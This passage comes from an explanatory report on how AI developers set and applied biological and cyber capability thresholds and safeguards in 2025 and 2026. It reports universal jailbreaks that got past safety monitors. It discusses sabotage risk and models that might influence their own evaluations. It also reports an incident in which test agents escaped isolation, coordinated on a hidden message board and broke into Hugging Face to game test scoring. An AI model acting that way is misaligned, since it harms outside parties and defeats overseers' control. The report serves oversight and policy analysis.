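GPT-Rosalind's early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research organization. Organizations of that size can easily prove who they are and employ people to keep an account secure. Students and small laboratories may find both harder, and NTI observed that advanced biological AI was becoming concentrated in managed programmes for organizations. Vetting can also fail. NTI cited reports that people were using Claude Mythos Preview without permission within days of its announcement, although Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners because of its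 cyber abilities.

### Which later models had the safeguards

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Standard to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Applying it to Sonnet 4.5 extended the safeguards to the cheaper, more widely used line of models, whose previous version, Sonnet 4, had been released under ASL-2 four months earlier. In October, Anthropic released its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2. It then trained a version of Haiku 4.5 as the stronger classifier that guards Sonnet 4.5.

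Anthropic had said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2. Its public log of policy changes, which runs to May 2026, has no entry for such a change, though the log mainly covers the wording of the policy. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had been below its threshold but still applied CBRN safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro. A developer that has already built the safeguards gains little by removing them, particularly if it expects its next model to need them.

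Safeguards that stay in place can become less effective when a model is used in new ways. In a February 2026 report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. The models had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

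In these tests, Anthropic saw some kinds of misuse that were rare or absent in ordinary conversation, and suspected that its usual training was less effective when a model works through a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* added that the problem had apparently gone unnoticed in the earlier model. Refusal training is only one layer of protection, but when it fails, the remaining safeguards are the classifiers and monitoring after the fact, which Anthropic had tested mostly against people typing questions.

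### What a year without known misuse can show

FAR.AI wrote in July 2026 that people had already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosive devices. Those cases involve more conventional attacks than the mass-casualty biological attacks that developers built these safeguards to prevent. Mass-casualty biological attacks would be rare even without the safeguards, so the absence of a known one would not show that the safeguards worked.

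In another invented example, suppose that without safeguards there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone uses a model in a serious biological attack that becomes known. Safeguards that work well reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent, and those that fail leave it unchanged. The probability of a year with no known attack is then 99.5 per cent if the safeguards work and 95 per cent if they fail. Someone who began by giving the safeguards a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that estimate to only about 51 per cent after one year with no known attack, and to about 61 per cent after ten. Reaching 95 per cent would take more than 60 such years.

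An attack would be far more informative. In the same example, a year with an attack is ten times as likely if the safeguards fail, so one such year should lower the estimated probability that they work from 50 per cent to about 9. The public would therefore learn of a failure quickly only by suffering an attack, which detect-then-respond is supposed to prevent.

The example also assumes that any attack, and the model used in it, would become publicly known. But a developer may not notice misuse if the jailbreak also evades its monitoring, and nobody monitors people who run open-weight models on their own computers. A year with no known attack involving Anthropic's models might also mean that an attacker had switched to a model with weaker protection.

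Developers could learn more from events that happen often enough to count. By recording when universal jailbreaks become public and when repairs take effect, they could test within months Anthropic's forecast that a public universal jailbreak would work on one day in every five to ten, without waiting for anyone to attempt an attack. Counting banned accounts would also help, though a rise could mean either more attempts or better detection.

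## Whether the thresholds had been crossed, and Anthropic's new policy of February 2026

The designations of 2025 did not establish whether any of the models could help a novice make a weapon. Google DeepMind answered the question for Deep Think in November, when it reported that the model had been below its threshold. Anthropic still had no answer for its own models in February 2026, nine months after it activated the ASL-3 Standard. By then, researchers had tested whether AI models made novices better at work in a real laboratory.

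### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest and longest trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The trial ran for eight weeks from 26 June 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Luca Righetti, who had questioned OpenAI's tests of o1-preview in 2024, was a senior author, and the Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders.

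The work imitated reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was one that is common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The researchers told participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

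The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At first these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocking by classifiers cannot explain the results.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
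| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell growth | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Core tasks, later statistical estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, later statistical estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

One fewer person finished the core tasks with AI than without it. The models did seem to help with growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

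Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, which also included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an 85.5 per cent probability that it helps at all. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main comparison. They also tracked how far people got, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, which suggests that the models helped people start and make progress even when they did not finish.

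### Why the trial does not settle the question

These results neither confirm nor rule out that the models gave novices significant help. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, but both groups finished at far lower rates. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If the odds had tripled, about 17 per cent of the AI group would have finished, roughly 2.6 times the share in the other group.

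All the intervals in the table end below 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable uplift in a real-world trial, so the mid-2025 models were probably within the limit on this measure. This evidence comes from laboratory work, whereas the uplift of 2.53 that had worried Anthropic about Opus 4 came from written plans.

However, a limit set for a whole attack is hard to apply to one part of it, because gains at successive stages can multiply. A factor of 1.42 at each of three independent stages gives about 2.9, and at each of five stages about 5.8. The gains in this trial did not multiply in this way. The estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, and with DNA assembly the AI group finished slightly less often than the other group. But the trial left out some stages of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody measured how much the models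 help with those.

The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, although the work includes judging the health of cells by eye. For DNA assembly, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Yet people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra effort alone might not have helped much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and specialized biology tools make fewer of these mistakes.

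The trial also casts some doubt on expert judgement, on which the designations of 2025 had relied heavily. In a companion study, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of participants completing the core tasks, from 12 per cent in the internet group to 27 per cent in the AI group. Both predictions were too high. If the specialists who questioned Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had similar expectations of how much advice helps a novice, they probably overestimated the danger too.

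### Later models and the biological thresholds

The trial suggested modest help, but on Anthropic's written tests Claude Opus 4.6 met or passed every ASL-3 cutoff except the one for evading the screening of DNA orders, according to its February 2026 system card. On the long-form virology tasks, a score above 80 per cent was supposed to rule ASL-3 in.

| Model | Virology task 1 | Virology task 2 |
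|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 90% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had passed the rule-in mark on both tasks, but Anthropic did not conclude that either model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. According to the card, no rule-in test is decisive by itself, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer consider all the evidence. That is sensible, since a written test can be misleading, but it also means that no score could have confirmed a crossing, so outsiders could learn very little from the rule-in mark.

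Later that month, Anthropic described the problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had looked for better evidence by supporting a large laboratory trial, apparently the one by Hong and colleagues, and it considered the results ambiguous too. It complained that more powerful models appear before such studies are complete. The laboratory work for that trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the 180 days before the results came out.

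It was also becoming unclear whether models had crossed the next biological threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. Anthropic therefore tested how much the model helped people with expertise. In a trial of creative biology, people with access to a model scored about twice as high as a control group, but the judges did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In a trial on writing a protocol for a difficult virus, people with a model made significantly fewer critical errors than those without one, but still made enough errors to make the protocols unworkable. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful in that trial than Opus 4.5. Specialists found it good at summarizing literature and brainstorming but not consistently useful for new problems, and noticed that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

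Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold and made no change to its safeguards, but it admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out". In May 2025, it had activated ASL-3 because of doubt about the lower threshold, even though every plan in that earlier trial had also contained a critical failure.

The two cases differ because helping a state programme is a much higher threshold and the evidence that Opus 4.6 had reached it was weaker. But on both occasions Anthropic's rules put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic had the next set of safeguards ready in 2025, but in 2026 it had not even published a definition of the next set, so a finding that it could not rule out CBRN-4 would have been much harder to act on.

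### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about a threshold unrelated to weapons. A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The concern is that such a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend by influencing how the company builds and tests its successors. Once a model crossed this threshold, the policy required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, a document that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing such aims and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

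When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", meaning both CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. With Opus 4.6, the standard tests were no longer useful for AI R&D-4, because the model had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set as the limit for a simple rule-out. The company therefore relied on its general impression of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer with the tools available then or soon, but some thought it might already be close if someone built powerful enough tools around it. This was a realistic concern, because an experimental set of tools had more than doubled the model's performance in one automated test.

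The 16 employees surveyed know the job in question better than any outsider, but they are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed without any dissenter appearing in the survey. They also worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could have used that work to influence its assessment. Anthropic found no evidence of such aims and considered the risk small, but expected the problem to grow as staff accept more code they do not fully understand.

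Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, because with Opus 4.5 it had promised one for every later model that was clearly more capable. In its policy changelog, Anthropic explained that it did not want to rely only on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

This response differed from the activation of ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold, and its policy at the time required it to act as though the model had. In February 2026, it said that the model had not crossed the threshold in question, but produced the required document anyway. That is not a precautionary designation under the definition used here, because Anthropic never treated whether the model had crossed the threshold as an open question.

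The practical effects differed even more. ASL-3 changed what users could get from the model and how staff could reach its weights. The sabotage report described risks and the existing safeguards against them, and the only other measure AI R&D-4 would have required, ASL-3 security, was already in place. A report cannot itself prevent sabotage, but it can expose a gap that the company then has to close, and it gives outsiders an argument to examine. If Anthropic has to write the report whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, it also gains less by insisting that the model has not.

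### Anthropic's account of its own system

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after it published the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0. In the announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped that the fixed thresholds in earlier versions would force its own staff to finish important safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade companies and governments to act together, and that governments would eventually help with measures too difficult for any one company.

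Anthropic said the thresholds had worked well inside the company. It had developed increasingly accurate classifiers because it needed to comply with ASL-3, and had found the whole standard feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some developers built similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union had also begun to require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

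The thresholds did much less to create agreement about the danger. Anthropic had imagined that a crossing would be a clear event, after which it could show others its evidence and ask them to act. Instead, it had models that might or might not have crossed a threshold. It could apply safeguards to its own products on that basis, but it admitted that its "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action by the whole industry. A precautionary designation is therefore less persuasive than a confirmed finding, because a company that does not know whether its own model is dangerous has little evidence to show a rival or a government that would have to pay for a joint response.

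Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first, and that the higher levels of its policy looked impossible to meet alone. It cited a RAND report that describes the strongest of the report's five security levels as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

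Williams and Freund point out another defect of the old system in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or to stop work. The more severe these consequences, the stronger the company's incentive not to make the declaration, and the less outsiders could trust a finding that a model was below the threshold.

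### What version 3.0 put in its place

The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
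| Helping expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by the AI system itself | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage |
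| Automating or greatly accelerating research in key fields | Experimental security projects, full records of AI development, tests of the model's aims, reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders and the system's own aims |

In the first row, Anthropic keeps the May 2025 safeguards in force for chemical and biological weapons, although the policy no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons. It expects to meet its recommendations for the industry both in that row and for sabotage. For new weapons, its plan is clearly weaker than its recommendation. For automated research, it says that it cannot guarantee safety by acting alone.

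The recommendations ask for "a strong argument" rather than a list of controls, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid for future models. Developers can then choose the best protection, but different companies will disagree about which arguments are strong. Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge the arguments, ideally under government authority.

Anthropic also dropped AI R&D-4, which it had described two weeks earlier as difficult to rule out, and the affirmative case that came with it. The new threshold for AI research is the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is much harder than doubling the productivity of researchers. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had earlier used the same measure for a higher level,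 AI R&D-5. The new policy made sabotage a separate category, which a model can reach without being able to replace a researcher, but the duty attached to it is mainly to report.

The new policy relies mainly on two new kinds of document. One of the two, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public, nonbinding goals for improving safeguards, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. One goal is to attack its own safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty do together. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two goals, launching experimental security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Neither shows much yet about whether the method works, since starting a project is easier than getting results from it.

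Risk Reports are due every three to six months. In each, Anthropic must state whether it thinks its models have crossed the thresholds, how much risk remains after safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover models that only staff can use, if those models add significant risk. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model capable of the dramatic acceleration described above and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. In April, version 3.2 also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons in May, and a fourth revision followed on 8 July.

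### The end of the pledge to pause

Until February 2026, the policy opened with Anthropic's 2023 promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A footnote made an exception for cases where rivals were less careful, but many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

Version 3.0 removes the promise and commits Anthropic to delaying a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic argues that if the careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

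Williams and Freund consider dropping the promise a real loss. In their view, an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act; admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then defending the release will not have the same effect. They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, and worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return.

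They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and stopped, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote to escape it, which would have tempted the company to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer to a promise the company would not keep. The argument is persuasive only if a pause was unlikely, as they had always believed. For anyone who thought Anthropic would stop, version 3.0 gives up the policy's strongest protection.

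### What the activations prove

Anthropic and its critics draw different lessons from the activations of 2025. Anthropic holds that the triggers produced safeguards that would otherwise have come later or not at all. There is good evidence for this from inside the company. Anthropic tightened its security and added classifiers to its best product, even though the classifiers cost money to run and blocked some paying customers, because under its policy it could not release the model otherwise. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed how much effort it took to build the ASL-3 protections. Testers later found biological safeguards much harder to break than others.

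The best reply is that other companies also had triggers, with different results. Google DeepMind applied its CBRN safeguards under a similar policy, yet FAR.AI later estimated that the safeguards on a newer Gemini model would be cheap to break. xAI added its filters without any capability threshold. A trigger can give people inside a company a deadline and an argument, but the quality of the safeguards depends on how much the company invests in them. Still, xAI's safeguards were the weakest of the four FAR.AI tested, which somewhat supports Anthropic's view.

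The system may also have worked only because the response was cheap. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it notes that it could apply ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost and that higher levels may be different. Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause. The sequence of events fits this explanation. Anthropic acted on its doubts about CBRN-3 when the safeguards were ready, responded to its doubts about AI R&D-4 with a document, and changed the policy before the more expensive requirements for CBRN-4 could take effect. If that pattern holds, capability triggers will work for moderate dangers but fail for the worst ones, because those require the most expensive safeguards.

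However, Anthropic's early classifiers blocked too much legitimate work and needed far more computation than the later ones. People reduced both problems through years of work, motivated in large part by the prospect of ASL-3. Some safeguards that are too burdensome today might become practical in the same way. That is less plausible for protecting a model against the best-equipped states, which Anthropic doubts any company can do without government help.

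Critics who distrust self-regulation object that Anthropic set the thresholds, judged its own models and then rewrote the rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the February revision as a matter of trust because it abandons many earlier commitments, including the commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, but say that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework". Both criticisms have some support in the record. Anthropic narrowed its security standard and dropped its promise to define ASL-4 shortly before it activated ASL-3, and it removed the AI R&D-4 threshold once that had become hard to rule out.

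In the most important decision, however, Anthropic chose the stricter standard. In May 2025, it could have used its own test results to argue that Opus 4 was safe enough for ASL-2, but it applied ASL-3 and has not lowered those protections since. Supporters of version 3.0 can also argue that the new system makes honesty easier, since Anthropic can now report that a model is dangerous without having to stop work. But this also means that admitting danger no longer has that consequence. Williams and Freund suggest some modest ways to restore a little of it, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain level of capability.

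The remaining objection is that the biological danger was overstated from the start. Hong and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this, though they do not go that far themselves. They conclude that good results on written tests may overestimate how much models help novices in a laboratory, and their participants had classifier-free access to the same models that developers were protecting. On this view, the designations hindered biologists in order to prevent something the models could hardly have done, and led the public to expect a danger that a proper experiment then failed to find.

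The trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 or o3 would have given a novice decisive help. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5, which participants had for only two weeks, and no evidence about Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which did not yet exist. Anthropic also could not have waited for the results. It released Opus 4 a month before the first laboratory session, and the results came out almost nine months after the release. If it had kept the ordinary safeguards until then and the trial had found a large uplift, anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have had those nine months to do it.

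## The first High and Critical cyber designations, 2026

A model's hacking skills are easier to test than its biological capabilities, because an evaluator can ask it to break into real software and see whether it succeeds. Cyberattacks are also far more common than biological attacks, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that had used Claude. Developers were therefore more likely to get a clear answer about whether a model had crossed a cyber threshold than a biological one, but they had less time to respond before someone got hurt.

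### GPT-5.3-Codex as High

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it warned that it expected its models to reach High capability in cybersecurity soon. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. As with its biological designations of 2025, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but applied the designation because it could not rule that out.

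A model is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past incidents that caused severe harm in these ways each required three skills. The company chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold, a score that signals a model may have reached High.

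| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Working consistently | 34 challenges with web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Completing an attack from start to finish | 15 simulated networks | 8 passed | 12 passed |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three canary thresholds. OpenAI had kept the model's predecessor below High because it was not consistent enough, yet the two models differed by only three points on the consistency test, or about three successes in 102 attempts. The improvement on the simulated networks was clearer, although a model needed only one success in 16 tries to pass a network. OpenAI considered good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder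 and lacked the clutter of a real company's systems.

The security company Irregular found less reason for concern. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in its test of long, multi-stage attacks, and did slightly worse than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws. The High designation was precautionary, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes it as a conservative stance that canary thresholds may trigger.

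The safeguards were looser than those for biology. Defenders need many of the same techniques as attackers, so OpenAI let anyone with an account use the advanced functions by default. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. The model refused clearly harmful requests, and monitors sent high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

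Testers repeatedly got past the main monitor. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests when the institute could try each up to 200 times. OpenAI did not delay the release over these results, arguing that the monitor was only one layer and that account reviews would catch people who got past it. Someone who repeats a forbidden request 200 times is easy to notice, but the reviewers also had many false alarms to deal with. On deliberately difficult examples, only about a quarter of the answers that the monitor flagged broke the rules.

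OpenAI also discussed what a capable hacking model might do inside the company without any malicious user. Its framework could be read as requiring safeguards for every internal use of a model rated High in cyber. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and promised to correct the wording. But it had no robust test of the ability to work alone for that long. It monitored its staff's use of coding models only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate to prevent harm.

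### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96 per cent of them to complete the attack 30 per cent of the time. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Even one complete run shows that the model can carry out the whole simulated attack, whereas no written biology test could show that a model can make a weapon.

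Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model. Version 3.0 of its policy, adopted in February, set no threshold for helping users carry out cyberattacks, so this restriction was not an activation in the sense used here. It suggests that a developer can respond to an obvious danger even when its policy sets no threshold for it.

When a company limits access to partners, it checks the customer and doesn't have to tell a defender's question from an attacker's. Partners also get a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. However, people reportedly gained unauthorized access within days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos in cyberattack tests, so the restriction could give partners only limited time.

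### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than High. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws, and build working attacks on them, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Hardened systems have extra protections against intruders, and the flaws must include the most severe kinds.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

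On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the immediate response as stricter security for the model and a pause in any internal work with it that did not yet meet the new requirements.

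At this stage the decision resembled the earlier precautionary designations. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had designated at that level.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, was weak evidence of its ability. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had first become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

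The strongest evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit new flaws. Company experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. When they asked it to try again on the official release, it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an account with few privileges.

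Irregular tested Astra too, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The hardest challenges in that set | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long, multi-stage attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind of attack the Critical threshold concerns. The test conditions may explain the difference. Irregular's version of the model had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's version could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies.

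Astra is therefore a confirmed crossing in the sense that OpenAI stated that the model had reached the threshold and supported this with working attacks instead of written answers. The published evidence gives less support for the word "many" in the threshold, since it describes one browser and one operating system that OpenAI's own staff considered hardened. No outside tester has reported the same result. Still, the remaining doubt is about how widely Astra can carry out such attacks, whereas with biology the doubt was whether the models could help a novice succeed at all.

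In the same system card, by contrast, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology only as a precaution. The model passed three of the four relevant tests, but two of those may have become too easy to be useful. It also fell short on troubleshooting published laboratory protocols. OpenAI said further laboratory trials might change its assessment.

### Controls during development and at release

For earlier designations, OpenAI had focused on protecting the public from a released model. For Astra, the framework also required safeguards while the model was still inside the company, because Astra could hack and act on its own.

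OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model and limited who could use them. Whenever the model used tools, monitors checked its reasoning and actions and alerted staff who could stop the work. Each new version had to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period. These requirements applied to training, testing and ordinary coding.

In assessing Astra for release, OpenAI considered two ways severe harm might happen. Someone could use Astra for an attack, or Astra could break into a system without being asked.

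OpenAI began the release on 3 September and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI has measured how much cyber capability it withholds from the ordinary version.

| Cyber task | Astra without Daybreak Blue | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an attack to show that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
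| Simulating an attack with the owner's permission | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

These restrictions depend on the model and its monitors resisting jailbreaks. Without any outside classifiers, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for Sol. Four private red-teaming companies, which could see which layer had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added defences against them. It still expected some universal jailbreaks to exist. These results are better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released with six known universal jailbreaks of its monitor, though the testers and criteria also changed.

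The safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that they might mistakenly stop tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. ChatGPT users can review a stopped action and continue, but a task run through the API ends. The monitor for unauthorized actions runs alongside the model and does not check each step in advance, so some harm could occur before it intervenes.

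### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, before OpenAI applied these controls to Astra, agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Astra was not involved. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

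The test, ExploitGym, requires agents to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not solve a task honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

OpenAI invited two employees of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

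The agents appear to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers that would prove a successful attack, but believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the activity did not improve their scores.

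Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, but rare behaviour matters at that scale. In a hypothetical example, if each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, there would be about an 86 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Others could then join without having had the idea themselves. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and refused to help, but this did not stop the rest.

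Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems, and staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

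### Why release safeguards did not protect the test

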